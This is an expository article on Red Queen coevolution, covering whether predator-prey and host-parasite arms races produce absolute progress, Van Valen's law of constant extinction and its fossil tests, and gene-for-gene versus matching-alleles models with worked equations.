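# Red Queen dynamics and whether coevolutionary arms races make absolute progress

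## Arms races, relative success and the argument for progress

Two or more populations coevolve when each changes the selection acting on the others. Cheetahs coevolve with gazelles, and parasites with their hosts. Faster gazelles leave slow cheetahs hungry, so later generations of cheetahs run faster, and faster cheetahs kill off the slower gazelles. Biologists call such a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations an arms race. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have copied the process by evolving programs and simulated robots against each other, hoping that each side would force the other to improve.

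It is hard to establish whether either side improves, because the obvious evidence, how often one side beats the other, depends on both sides. Predators catch no more prey than before if both sides improve at the same pace or if neither improves. The question is whether arms races make absolute progress, meaning improvement against a fixed set of opponents or tests rather than against opponents that also change.

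### Success against an opponent that changes

In biology, an organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that scores a population of candidate solutions and copies the better ones with random changes, and a candidate's fitness is its score. When the task stays fixed, such as a robot crossing an empty room, the score is an absolute measure, so a higher score in generation 500 than in generation 100 means a better robot, apart from luck.

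Fitness scores are not a reliable measure of progress when they depend on an opponent. In the experiments of *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), simulated predator robots chase prey robots around an arena three metres square. A predator scores more the sooner it touches its prey, and the prey's score is one minus the predator's, so if both improve at the same rate, neither score changes. The champion, or elite, is the individual with the highest instantaneous fitness, which is its score against the opponents of its own generation. The champion has therefore only outscored its rivals against the opponents that existed at the time.

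To compare champions from different times, we need to know how each would do against the same opponents. A payoff matrix gives this information in a table showing the result of every strategy against every other. In nature, nobody sees the whole table because animals meet only their contemporaries, so each generation reveals the result of just one pairing.

Suppose a naturalist finds that 30% of a predator's attacks succeed in every generation. Two very different histories fit this record.

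McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, model a race in which both sides get faster. Running speeds in each population vary around a mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins each encounter. The chance of a kill is then p = Φ((ȳ − x̄)/√2), where ȳ is the mean speed of the predators, x̄ is the mean speed of the prey and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the difference in mean speed matters, so predators that are 0.74 units slower than their prey on average make a kill in 30% of encounters, and this rate stays the same as long as both populations speed up equally. If both gain 1.48 units, modern predators hunting ancestral prey would be 0.74 units faster on average and would make a kill in 70% of encounters, while ancestral predators hunting modern prey would do so in about 6%.

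In the other history, both sides are going round in a circle. The predators have three ways of hunting, the prey have three ways of avoiding capture, and this invented payoff matrix gives the share of attacks that succeed:

| | Prey hide | Prey sprint | Prey herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators rush | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Predators search | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Predators ambush | 10% | 50% | 30% |

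In a hypothetical example, predators begin by rushing and prey by hiding. Searching works best against hidden prey and sprinting works best against a rush, so selection moves the predators to searching while it moves the prey to sprinting. Searchers catch 30% of sprinters. The predators then turn to ambush and the prey to herding, and the catch rate is again 30%. After one more step, the predators are rushing and the prey are hiding again. Real populations would not switch all at once, and a real record would fluctuate a little. Averaged over the three kinds of prey, each way of hunting succeeds 30% of the time, so the predators never get better at hunting.

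Testing predators against prey from a single past generation cannot show whether the predators are making progress or cycling. In the cycling population, predators catch 50% of prey from one generation earlier, which looks like progress, but they catch 10% of prey from two generations earlier and 30% from three generations earlier.

The same ambiguity affects fitness records that change over time. Simione and Nolfi (2019), who evolve predator and prey robots in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, point out that when one population's fitness rises, either it has improved or its opponents have got worse.

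The Red Queen effect is continual adaptation that brings no lasting gain in success because the opponents adapt too. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen drags Alice along at a sprint, only for Alice to find herself where she started. The Queen explains that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". The zoologist Richard Dawkins uses the phrase in this sense in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), but warns against reading it as mathematically exact, as if relative success could not change at all. The name is also attached to hypotheses distinct from the effect. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the character in 1973 to explain why a species' risk of extinction seemed not to depend on its age, and other biologists use the name for the theory that sexual reproduction persists because parasites keep adapting to their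 hosts. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three modes of coevolution under the name.

### Dawkins and Krebs on arms races

Most later discussion goes back to Dawkins and Krebs (1979), *Arms races between and within species*. Wadhawan (2013) quotes their argument at length in *Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle*. They begin by asking why evolution should ever keep going in one direction. Climate gives it no steady direction, because a cold spell favours thick coats, a warm spell favours thin ones, and the next change is as likely to undo the last as to continue it. Living enemies are different because they are themselves under selection. Any improvement in predators alters the selection on prey, whose response alters the selection on predators, and the result may be a runaway escalation.

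They did not suggest that arms races cause most evolutionary change. They thought races between species competing for the same thing were unlikely to matter much, since competitors tend to diverge instead. They expected more from races between attackers and defenders. One of their cases was the cuckoo, whose hosts are good at spotting a foreign egg but still feed a foreign chick.

Dawkins and Krebs also asked which side should be ahead. Their life-dinner principle, adapted from Aesop, holds that the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses the race may still breed, but a rabbit that loses is dead. Other things being equal, selection for escaping should therefore be stronger than selection for catching.

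McLean and colleagues tested this reasoning forty-five years later and found that it often fails. In their model selection is stronger on the prey only when

b < (ap)² × (N_y/N_x) × (μ_y/μ_x).

Here a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, p is the share that succeed, N_y and N_x are the numbers of predators and prey, μ_y and μ_x are their death rates from causes other than hunger and predation, and b sets how steeply a predator's risk of death rises when it catches little. The condition is met when predation accounts for a larger share of prey deaths than hunger does of predator deaths. With ten prey per predator, one attack per predator per month, 30% success and equal mortality from other causes, predation kills prey at a rate of 3% a month, and the life-dinner principle holds only if predators starve at a lower rate. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often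 by a lot, which reduces the danger to each prey animal. Dawkins later called this the rare-enemy principle. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle has some validity as a metaphor but that other features of the race easily override it. They also cite food-web studies in which traits for catching food evolve faster than traits for avoiding capture, the opposite of what one would expect if the principle applied everywhere.

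Neither principle establishes whether the race makes either side better in absolute terms. In 1986, Dawkins credited arms races with most of whatever progressiveness evolution has, but he distinguished better equipment from greater success. Cheetahs may become better equipped to kill gazelles without becoming more successful at killing them. In its purest form, he wrote, the idea implies "absolutely zero progress in the success rate" on both sides alongside definite progress in their equipment. Forest trees show how wasteful this can be. A tree gains only by being taller than its neighbours, so the canopy rises over the generations while the sunlight stays the same and every tree uses more resources to grow.

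He then proposed a test. If a time machine could bring together predators from one era and prey from another, the later animals, whether predators or prey, would "run rings round" the earlier ones. Dawkins thought nobody could ever run this experiment, but biologists have since found ways to do it with organisms that survive storage. He added that improvement is fitful and sometimes reverses, that changes in climate can swamp it, and that each species has several enemies at once, which is one reason why cheetahs have not become even faster.

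Dawkins and Krebs had themselves listed four ways for a race to end:

- One side drives the other to extinction.
- One side reaches an optimum, and thereby prevents the other from reaching its own.
- Both sides settle at a mutual local optimum, a state that neither can improve on by small steps. Their example is the coevolution of flowers and bees.
- The race never settles and cycles endlessly.

A race may produce much improvement before it ends in extinction or at an optimum, while a cycle can go on forever and produce none. The improvement might even lead to the extinction. Dawkins and Krebs suggested in their conclusion, quoted in the blog post *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008), that a runaway race could eventually hasten the extinction of the lineage running it. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, the first experiments in evolving competing robots consistently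 ended in cycles.

### The argument in five premises

It is tempting to go straight from "both sides keep adapting" to "both sides keep getting better". Spelled out, the inference needs five premises:

1. Selection improves each side against its present opponents.
2. Superiority is transitive: if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.
3. Each side keeps the abilities that beat its earlier opponents.
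4. The two sides stay closely enough matched for selection to work.
5. A population that can beat all its past opponents will also do well against opponents it has never met.

If all five hold, each side makes absolute progress, however flat its record.

Premise 1 supplies the individual steps. Without it, a flat record means only that nothing is happening. The premise may not hold, because selection can be weak, as it is on prey whose predators are rare, and because it needs inherited differences to act on. Strong selection can use up those differences, as critics of the life-dinner principle have argued about prey.

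For the steps to add up to progress, superiority must also be transitive. Speed is transitive, so a runner who is faster than the second-fastest is faster than everybody else. The hunting methods in the payoff matrix lack this property. Each change of method raises the hunters' success against the prey then living from 30% to 50%, so premise 1 is true at every step, but three such improvements return them to their original method. Simione and Nolfi describe a loop in which each population has only two strategies, and each switch is the best available reply to the other population's current strategy.

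Premise 3 overlaps with transitivity. If all strategies lay on one scale, a population that had risen above its old opponents would still beat them without keeping specific defenses against them. But most contests depend on several abilities, and selection maintains only those that are useful against current opponents. Consider a beetle that feeds on a plant with two possible poisons. A beetle resistant to both would do better against the plant than any other, so the contest itself doesn't force a cycle. But if the plant stops making one poison for a few thousand generations, and resistance to it uses energy, beetles without that resistance will take over. The plant can then bring the old poison back. Even an ability on a single scale, such as speed, can decline if it takes a lot of resources to maintain and the enemies that made it necessary have gone.

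The running model shows why the two sides must stay matched. A small change in either side's mean speed affects the kill rate in proportion to e^(−(x̄ − ȳ)²/4), which is largest when the two means are equal. If the predators are four units faster, they win 99.8% of encounters, and a slight gain in prey speed changes the kill rate by less than a fiftieth of what it would in an even race. Selection then hardly favours faster prey, because they die almost as often as the rest, or faster predators, because they already catch nearly everything. McLean and colleagues find that some of their simulated races run away to this extreme while others settle at an intermediate success rate. People who build artificial races often balance them by hand. The robot experiments in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* gave the prey a top wheel speed of 10 radians per second and the predators only 8.5,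 to stop either side from reaching the maximum or minimum score.

Dawkins's time machine argument requires only premises 1 to 4, because it matches animals against opponents their own lineage faced in the past. Absolute progress requires more, because the fixed set of opponents that defines it may include some the lineage never faced. Formal treatments therefore distinguish progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents. A population might defeat every ancestor of its enemy by exploiting a weakness peculiar to that enemy's line, yet lose to an unfamiliar opponent that lacks the weakness.

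Species that people introduce to a new continent are strangers of this kind. Some people think Australia's native animals lose to such invaders because the natives are outdated, as if the invaders came from a more advanced stage of the same arms race. Dawkins thought there might be a good case for this view, but that people seldom made it.

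## Van Valen's Red Queen and the law of constant extinction

Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, expected groups of organisms to become more likely to die out as they aged. He found instead that age made no difference to their risk of extinction (Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth, 2017, *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis*). Several leading journals, including *Nature*, rejected his paper, "A New Evolutionary Law" (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*). Van Valen then started his own journal, *Evolutionary Theory*, and published the paper as its first article in 1973.

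Van Valen judged success by survival. The share of attacks that succeed describes one contest between two species, but extinction depends on everything a species has to cope with, including competitors, parasites and the weather. If adaptation made species steadily better at coping, long-established groups should be less likely to go extinct than new ones.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

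Van Valen used data on about 25,000 groups, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, a chapter of an online textbook. For each major group, such as the brachiopods (clam-like shellfish from a separate lineage), he recorded how long each family or genus lasted. He counted how many lasted at least 10 million years, how many at least 20 million, and so on, regardless of when they arose. The horizontal axis of the resulting survivorship curve shows age, not date.

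Suppose that extinction removes a fixed fraction λ of the surviving families in each million years, however old they are. If N(t) is the number that reach age t and N₀ is the number at the start, then

dN/dt = −λN, so N(t) = N₀ exp(−λt).

Taking logarithms gives ln N(t) = ln N₀ − λt, a straight line with slope −λ. If the risk grew with age, the line would get steeper, as it does for humans, who are much more likely to die at ninety than at twenty. If the risk fell, the line would flatten.

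Of the extinct brachiopod families, 180 lasted at least 10 million years and only four lasted more than 250 million. If the line between those points is straight on a logarithmic scale, 4 = 180 exp(−240λ), so λ = ln(45)/240, or about 0.016 per million years. Each family then has about a 1.6% risk of extinction in every million years. The half-life, the time in which half of the survivors disappear, is ln 2/λ, or about 44 million years. A family that has lasted 200 million years has the same even chance of lasting another 44 million as one that has lasted only 10 million.

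Two counts are enough to fix the slope but not to show that the line is straight, so Van Valen relied on the counts in between. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), he dismissed formal tests of straightness as futile, because errors and biases in fossil data ensure that no observed curve is exactly straight. He was right about the data, but this leaves no agreed point at which a bent curve would count against the law. He also found by simulation that a curve can look straight even when it combines groups with different extinction risks. If two groups are equally numerous and their risks differ by a factor of less than about three, the bend in the combined curve is hard to detect.

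The slopes differ between groups. Early trilobites died out at about twice the rate of late ones, according to *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a blog post that quotes the 1973 paper at length. So Van Valen had to explain why a group's extinction risk depended on its way of life but not on its age.

### A struggle over a fixed supply of energy

Van Valen's explanation in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980) begins with competition for energy. The floor of a mature forest is dark because the leaves above have absorbed most of the light, which the plants below then cannot use. Animals and fungi compete in the same way for the carbon compounds that plants make, which can be burned only once. If the total supply stays roughly constant, one species can gain energy only if others lose it. Van Valen measured a species' fitness by the food energy it controls, not by its number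 of offspring. He held that any change in one species' fitness brings "an equal and opposite net change" in the combined fitness of all the species it interacts with.

A species' surroundings can then get worse even in a constant climate, because every improvement in a competitor, predator or parasite deprives the species of some energy. Under Van Valen's law, the effective environment (the conditions a species faces) "deteriorates at a stochastic constant rate", meaning that the rate fluctuates around a fixed average. A species can adapt and regain what it lost, but its neighbours adapt too, so on average no species gets ahead, and those that fail to keep up die out.

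This does not yet explain why age gives no protection. If the same kind of setback kept recurring, it would remove the vulnerable species first, and the curve would flatten as only resistant ones remained. Van Valen's answer was that setbacks come in many kinds, so surviving one gives little protection against the next. A species that withstands a new parasite may still be driven extinct by a new competitor, and species vulnerable to the parasite accumulate while it is absent.

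Van Valen did not think the balance was exact. In 1980, he called the zero-sum constraint "a realistic idealization" and listed situations where it does not apply, such as the colonisation of new habitats and the great extinction crises.

### Do gains and losses have to cancel out?

The biologist John Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that constant extinction follows only if gains and losses balance exactly, and that nothing in ecology guarantees such a balance. His lag load measures how far a species falls short of the best form it could take in its present surroundings. A species with a larger lag evolves faster, which reduces its own lag and increases that of other species.

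A simplified version with identical species shows why the balance matters. Let L be the average lag, let kL be the rate at which each species makes up ground, and let c be the total ground that other species lose for each unit that one species gains. Then

dL/dt = (c − 1)kL.

The lag, and with it the risk of extinction, stays constant only if c = 1, the zero-sum case. If k is 1 per million years and c is 0.9, the lag halves about every seven million years and evolution gradually stops. If c is 1.1 instead, the lag doubles about every seven million years.

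Stenseth and Maynard Smith (1984) let the number of species vary along with the lag. They found two regimes, in which evolution either continues even though the physical environment is constant or stops, which is called stasis. The simplified model can reproduce both if c rises with the number of species, because each has more neighbours to harm, and if a larger lag drives more species extinct. When c is above 1, the lag grows and extinctions reduce the number of species until c falls to 1. Evolution then continues at a steady rate. But if c is below 1 even when the community is full, the lag shrinks to nothing and evolution stops until the climate or some other physical condition changes. The zero-sum balance can therefore result from interactions between species, but a given community may not reach it.

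Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, deny that species adapt continually, that living things are important causes of extinction, and that the supply of resources is fixed.

They have good grounds for denying continual adaptation, because many fossil species show no lasting change for tens of thousands to millions of years. They think most species are adequate, not optimal. Mussels grow faster and larger below the tide line, but most live between the tides, where predators are less active. They survive well enough there without showing signs of continual evolution. However, fossils rarely preserve traits like disease resistance, so a species with an unchanging shell may still have been evolving.

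Vermeij and Roopnarine built a game with three species, each with a single trait. A change in one species' trait pushes each of the other two in either the same or the opposite direction, which gives 64 possible communities. All three traits kept moving in one direction in only three of them. In eight more, two species kept changing while the third stood still, and in the other 53, every trait either stood still or swung back and forth. Vermeij and Roopnarine infer that the Red Queen would apply to fewer than 5% of three-species interactions. That follows only if all 64 communities are equally common in nature, which nobody has shown. Their estimate also counts endless swings as stasis, although populations that cycle keep adapting.

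Vermeij and Roopnarine point out that the convincing cases of one species driving another extinct come from islands and lakes. Elsewhere the victims usually survive in refuges, such as deep water, where their enemies are absent or ineffective. Vermeij and Roopnarine allow for exceptions in once-isolated regions such as Australia and South America, where mammals from larger continents may have wiped out native ones.

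The disagreement over resources is partly about time scales. Vermeij and Roopnarine cite geochemical evidence that the concentration of phosphate, a nutrient that limits growth in the sea, was nearly seven times higher in the past 145 million years than in the 400 million years before. Van Valen's evidence showed only that worldwide photosynthesis had stayed constant to within a factor of ten, so it cannot rule out a rise of that size. But a species that lasts a few million years would experience very little of such a slow rise, so a fixed supply may be a fair approximation for it. Over longer periods, two rivals could both gain as the supply grew.

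### Fossil tests of the law and its explanation

Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2008), in *The Red Queen Revisited*, found that for most of the past 540 million years, older genera of marine animals had a lower risk of extinction than younger ones. Older genera tend to contain more species and occupy larger areas, which could make them safer even if every species faced a constant risk. After the researchers controlled for both factors, some effect of age remained, strongest among the youngest genera and absent among the older ones. They warn that uneven fossil sampling, or the way palaeontologists define genera, could have produced the pattern.

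The decline in extinction risk with age could also arise without any genus becoming more resistant. If half of all genera have a constant extinction risk of 15% per million years and the other half a constant risk of 5%, the average risk starts at 10%. After 20 million years, about 5% of the vulnerable genera and 37% of the robust ones remain, so the average risk among survivors has dropped to about 6%. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues modelled this effect with a single fitted parameter in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (2026) and reproduced the pattern in a large compendium of marine genera. Van Valen restricted his law to ecologically similar groups, so a mixture of groups with different constant risks does not refute it.

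The shape of the curve is also a weak test of his explanation, because the Red Queen hypothesis may be compatible with both a straight curve and a bent one. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, argues that it is unclear whether young species generally die out faster, and that the hypothesis could accommodate this if they do. Young species often occupy small areas, for instance, which makes them vulnerable whatever their enemies are doing.

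The law of constant extinction may hold only in stable periods. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* (2022) estimates a parameter that equals 1 when an insect lineage's age has no effect on its extinction risk and exceeds 1 when risk rises with age. Around the mass extinction 252 million years ago, the estimate was 9.2 (95% credible interval 2.4 to 18.7), so older lineages were at greater risk. The estimate was 2.3 for a stable period before the crisis and 1.8 for one after it. Both intervals include 1, and the paper presents this as support for Van Valen, but the interval for the earlier period, 0.6 to 4.7, is also consistent with a strong effect of age.

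Quental and Marshall (2013) examined decline in 19 groups of land mammals from the past 66 million years, all of them extinct or in decline. The groups shrank because fewer new genera arose and more died out, and the two causes contributed about equally. The losses were too systematic to be due to chance, and Quental and Marshall concluded that the groups had failed to keep pace with a deteriorating environment. Solé counts this as strong support for the Red Queen over physical causes. But the specific cause of the decline is unclear, and a deteriorating environment could include a worsening climate.

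In 2001 the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky proposed the rival Court Jester hypothesis, which holds that species seldom evolve or die out except in response to unpredictable changes in the physical environment, such as climate shifts. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life favours this hypothesis, citing lions and hyenas, which have fought each other in Africa for about three million years without either changing much in form. Other researchers think the Red Queen applies over short periods and small areas, and the Court Jester over long periods and large areas. *Late Cretaceous ammonoids show that drivers of diversification are regionally heterogeneous* (2024) fits this division, since ammonoid diversity held back the origin of new ammonoids most clearly in the smaller regions.

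Žliobaitė and colleagues separate the roles of competition and the environment differently, by the stage a group has reached. Mammal genera typically spread, peak, and then dwindle. The team expected competition to matter most at the peak and the environment to matter most at extinction. They measured competition by the average number of genera found at each fossil site, and the environment by the average height of the animals' tooth crowns, which reflects how productive the vegetation was. The table shows how each measure correlates with the rates at which genera peaked and died out. The numbers in brackets are the averages from a random simulation with the same number of time periods.

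| Region and number of time periods | Competition and peak | Environment and peak | Competition and extinction | Environment and extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 18 | 0.48 (0.18) | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.11 (−0.14) | 0.55 (0.12) |
| Europe, 13 | 0.86 (0.23) | 0.14 (0.01) | 0.47 (−0.10) | 0.63 (0.11) |
| Turkana Basin, East Africa, 6 | 0.87 (0.32) | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.78 (−0.02) | 0.65 (0.09) |

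In North America and Europe, as expected, competition correlates more strongly with a group's peak and the environment more strongly with its extinction. The Turkana Basin shows the reverse, though the difference at the peak is slight and six periods are too few to be conclusive. Genera at a crowded site also may not have been competing. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest renaming the law the "Law of Constant Peaking", since the start of a group's decline, rather than its extinction, may be what does not depend on its age.

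### Constant risk and absolute improvement

If species never adapted and volcanic eruptions wiped out 1.6% of them every million years, their survivorship curve would be as straight as the one for brachiopods. It would also be straight if species and their enemies kept improving equally fast, or if they kept changing without any lasting improvement. Van Valen saw no conflict between his law and progress. According to *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis*, he allowed that species may improve over time even though new setbacks keep arriving.

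A constant risk of extinction implies that a lineage's adaptations bring it no lasting security. It does not establish whether later species are harder to kill than earlier ones, because the survivorship curve compares lineages by age and pools those that lived at different times. Comparing extinction rates across dates addresses that question more directly. Solé reports that modern mammal species are as likely to die out as their ancestors of 200 million years ago. Alroy (2008) found in *Dynamics of origination and extinction in the marine fossil record* that extinction rates among marine animals fell over the past 540 million years, though he suspected that biases in classification might explain the trend.

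Neither result measures improvement, because extinction also depends on factors that have little to do with beating enemies. Many groups of mammals evolved larger bodies, and Vermeij and Roopnarine note that large species tended to die out sooner. Larger predators may win more fights and still be at greater risk, if only because the same territory feeds fewer of them.

### Shells and shell-breakers

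Better evidence of improvement comes from animals' weapons and defenses. Vermeij argued in *Evolution and Escalation* (1987) that enemies have become more dangerous over the history of life and that their victims have become better defended. His main case was the sea floor during the Mesozoic, the age of the dinosaurs. Shell-crushing crabs, lobsters and fish became more diverse, as did snails that drill through shells. In shallow warm seas, shells with narrow openings, thick lips, knobs and spines became more common, while loosely coiled shells that break easily became rarer. Healed scars on shells also became more common.

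The scars are ambiguous in the same way as a catch rate, since each marks an attack that the snail survived. More scars could mean more attacks, stronger shells or less capable crabs. Shell shape is firmer evidence because a thick-lipped shell withstands more force than a thin one, whichever predators are alive at the time.

Vermeij's escalation does not require each side to drive the other. He thought predators adapt mostly to their own enemies and rivals, so the snails may have responded to crabs whose claws evolved largely for other reasons. In that case, the snails improved without a coevolutionary arms race in Dawkins and Krebs's sense. Escalation does not require a zero-sum world either, so Vermeij could defend it while rejecting the Red Queen. With Roopnarine, he compares the history of life to a growing economy in which antagonists can improve together. They expect this improvement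 to come in episodes, when warming or the movement of continents releases more resources.

Some of the supposed losers, such as crinoids (relatives of starfish) and brachiopods, once lived at a wider range of depths and are now largely confined to deep water, where enemies are less effective. Many groups made this retreat around 34 million years ago, during major climatic change, so predators may not have been the only cause. A stronger shell gives a snail little defence against a starfish that pushes its stomach into the opening and digests the soft body there, so the thicker shells show progress against crushing rather than against predators in general.

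## Escalation, cycling and chasing between hosts and parasites

Some parasites can infect only hosts whose molecules fit their own, so a host that escapes one strain may be vulnerable to another. Infectivity and resistance therefore can't always be ranked on a single scale, as the strength of a shell can. Whether hosts and parasites can improve by evolving against each other depends partly on which parasites can infect which hosts.

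### Three modes under one name

Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three modes of Red Queen coevolution: escalation, fluctuation and chase.

In escalation, the outcome of a contest depends on the difference between two traits, and each side gains by having more of its own trait. Newts protect themselves with poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. Camellias protect their seeds with thick fruit walls, and the weevils that attack the seeds have long snouts. Better types replace worse ones in a series of replacements that geneticists call selective sweeps.

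In fluctuation, parasites do best on hosts they match, so selection favours parasites that match the most common hosts. Rare host types escape infection and become common, until the parasites that match them spread too. The same types rise and fall repeatedly, as seems to happen in some freshwater snails and the flatworms that infect them. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, because a type loses its advantage as it becomes more frequent.

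In a chase, too, the attacker gains by matching its victim, but the traits vary continuously and usually in several respects. Victims evolve away from their pursuers in any direction open to them, and the pursuers follow. Brockhurst and colleagues give the example of crossbills, finches whose bills match the cones of the lodgepole pines they feed on. New types spread in sweeps, as in escalation, but they only have to differ from what the pursuers are adapted to and need not be better overall.

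Biologists use the term "Red Queen dynamics" inconsistently. Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues (2013), in *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen*, note that both repeated sweeps and oscillations fit Van Valen's definition, but that most authors reserve the term for oscillations. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* treats arms races and Red Queen coevolution as opposites. Rabajante, Tubay and colleagues (2015), in *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system*, use a stricter definition, which requires every type to take a turn as the most common, with oscillations of about the same size. A report that two species "show Red Queen dynamics" may therefore mean that both are improving or that both are cycling.

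One pair of species can show more than one mode of coevolution. In wild flax and its rust fungus, differences between distant populations fit escalation, while changes within a single population over a few years fit fluctuation.

### Ranked types and matching types

Two simple genetic models represent the difference between contests with a scale and contests without one. The gene-for-gene model comes from Harold Flor's work on flax and the fungus that causes flax rust. A plant with a resistance gene can recognise a substance the fungus produces and block the infection. A fungus that avoids recognition can infect both resistant and susceptible plants. Plant pathologists call such a fungus virulent, and one that the plant can recognise avirulent.

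| Gene-for-gene | Avirulent parasite | Virulent parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible host | infection | infection |
| Resistant host | no infection | infection |

In the matching-alleles model, recognition has the opposite effect. Thrall, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Epidemiological and Evolutionary Outcomes in Gene-for-Gene and Matching Allele Models*, explain that a parasite may need a particular feature of its host to infect it. Each parasite allele (a version of a gene) works only on hosts with the corresponding allele.

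| Matching alleles | Parasite type 1 | Parasite type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Host type 1 | infection | no infection |
| Host type 2 | no infection | infection |

In the gene-for-gene table, a resistant host does at least as well as a susceptible one against either parasite, and a virulent parasite does at least as well as an avirulent one on either host. With several genes, this ranking allows real progress, because each added gene is an improvement against a fixed set of opponents. Suppose there are three resistance genes and three matching virulence genes, giving eight possible types of parasite. A parasite can infect a plant only if it has a virulence gene for each of the plant's resistance genes. All eight types can infect a plant with no resistance genes, four can infect a plant with one, two can infect a plant with two, and only one can infect a plant with all three.

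In the matching-alleles table, each host resists one parasite and each parasite infects one host, so no host or parasite is best overall. Which ones do best depends entirely on which opponents are common.

Biologists have argued about which model is more realistic. Some thought the gene-for-gene model was prevalent in plants, while others thought plants followed matching alleles, and there is evidence for both models across plants and animals (Buckingham and Ashby 2022, *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*). Many real interactions may lie in between, with parasites that infect one host well and another poorly. Their review covered 219 theoretical papers. Among those that modelled distinct genetic types, 98 assumed that every type is equally specialised, as in matching alleles, and 69 assumed that some types have a broader range than others. The matching model is easier to analyse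 and readily produces the cycles that many theorists wanted to study, so its popularity does not show that it is more common in nature.

### Two hosts and two parasites

The smallest matching model has two types on each side. Let h be the share of hosts that are type 1, and p the share of parasites that are type 1. A type 1 host meets a matching parasite with probability p, and a type 2 host does so with probability 1 − p. If infection reduces a host's growth rate by s, then type 1 hosts lose sp and type 2 hosts lose s(1 − p), which gives type 1 an advantage of s(1 − 2p). If infecting a host raises a parasite's growth rate by t, type 1 parasites have an advantage of t(2h − 1). Each share then changes at the rate

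h′ = s h(1 − h)(1 − 2p)

p′ = t p(1 − p)(2h − 1).

The factors h(1 − h) and p(1 − p) appear because selection can change a population's make-up only while both types are present. *Host-parasite coevolution in populations of constant and variable size* (Song, Gokhale and colleagues, 2015) studies the case where s and t are equal and points out that it is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ.

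These equations have a quantity that never changes. Differentiating the logarithms of h(1 − h) and p(1 − p) gives

d/dt ln[h(1 − h)] = s(1 − 2p)(1 − 2h)

d/dt ln[p(1 − p)] = −t(1 − 2p)(1 − 2h).

If we multiply the host equation by t, multiply the parasite equation by s, and add them, the right-hand sides cancel. So

C = t ln[h(1 − h)] + s ln[p(1 − p)]

is constant. C is highest when both shares are one half, and it falls without limit as either share approaches 0 or 1. Its value therefore works like height on a hill with a single summit, and the populations must follow a contour line around that summit. Each contour is a closed loop. The summit is the only point with all four types present where both shares stand still, so populations that start anywhere else go round their loop for ever.

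Suppose that s and t are both 0.1 per generation, that 90% of hosts are type 1, and that the parasites are evenly split. Because s and t are equal, the product h(1 − h)p(1 − p) must stay at 0.0225, which gives these points along the loop:

| Stage | Hosts of type 1 | Parasites of type 1 | Encounters that cause infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 82% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
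| 4 | 18% | 82% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 18% | 18% | 70% |
| 7 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 8 | 82% | 18% | 30% |

At stage 1, type 1 parasites find a match in nine encounters out of ten, so they spread. Once type 1 parasites are in the majority, type 1 hosts do worse than type 2 hosts and begin to decline. By stage 5, type 1 hosts are rare and type 1 parasites are losing ground. When type 1 parasites become the minority, type 1 hosts recover, and after stage 8 the populations return to stage 1. The loop takes about 160 generations. Smaller loops are quicker, and those close to the summit take about 126.

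Selection is effective throughout. If m is the share of encounters that cause infection, the equations give

m′ = t p(1 − p)(2h − 1)² − s h(1 − h)(2p − 1)².

Neither term can change sign, because selection on parasites never lowers the infection rate and selection on hosts never raises it. Each side therefore always adapts to its present opponents. *Host–parasite coevolution* similarly divides changes in average fitness into the effect of selection on one species and the effect of changes in the other. In the two-type model, the two effects cancel over a complete loop, and the infection rate averages exactly 50%.

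Yet no genotype is better overall. If we test hosts from any stage of the cycle against a fixed panel with equal numbers of both parasites, the parasites infect half of them, whatever the value of h. The first premise of the argument for progress, improvement against present opponents, holds throughout. But superiority is not transitive, and hosts cannot keep their old defences, because a host resists one type of parasite only by being vulnerable to the other.

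Host and parasite types can also cycle in more complicated models. Rabajante and colleagues simulated up to 20 types of host and 20 types of parasite and found that each type still took a turn as the most common. These cycles required that no host resisted every parasite and no parasite infected every host, and they arose under a narrower range of conditions as the number of types grew. Engelstädter and Bonhoeffer (2009), in *Red Queen Dynamics with Non-Standard Fitness Interactions*, drew the effects of infection at random instead of assuming neat matches between host and parasite types. Many of their simulated populations fluctuated persistently, provided that what was good for the parasite was usually bad for the host.

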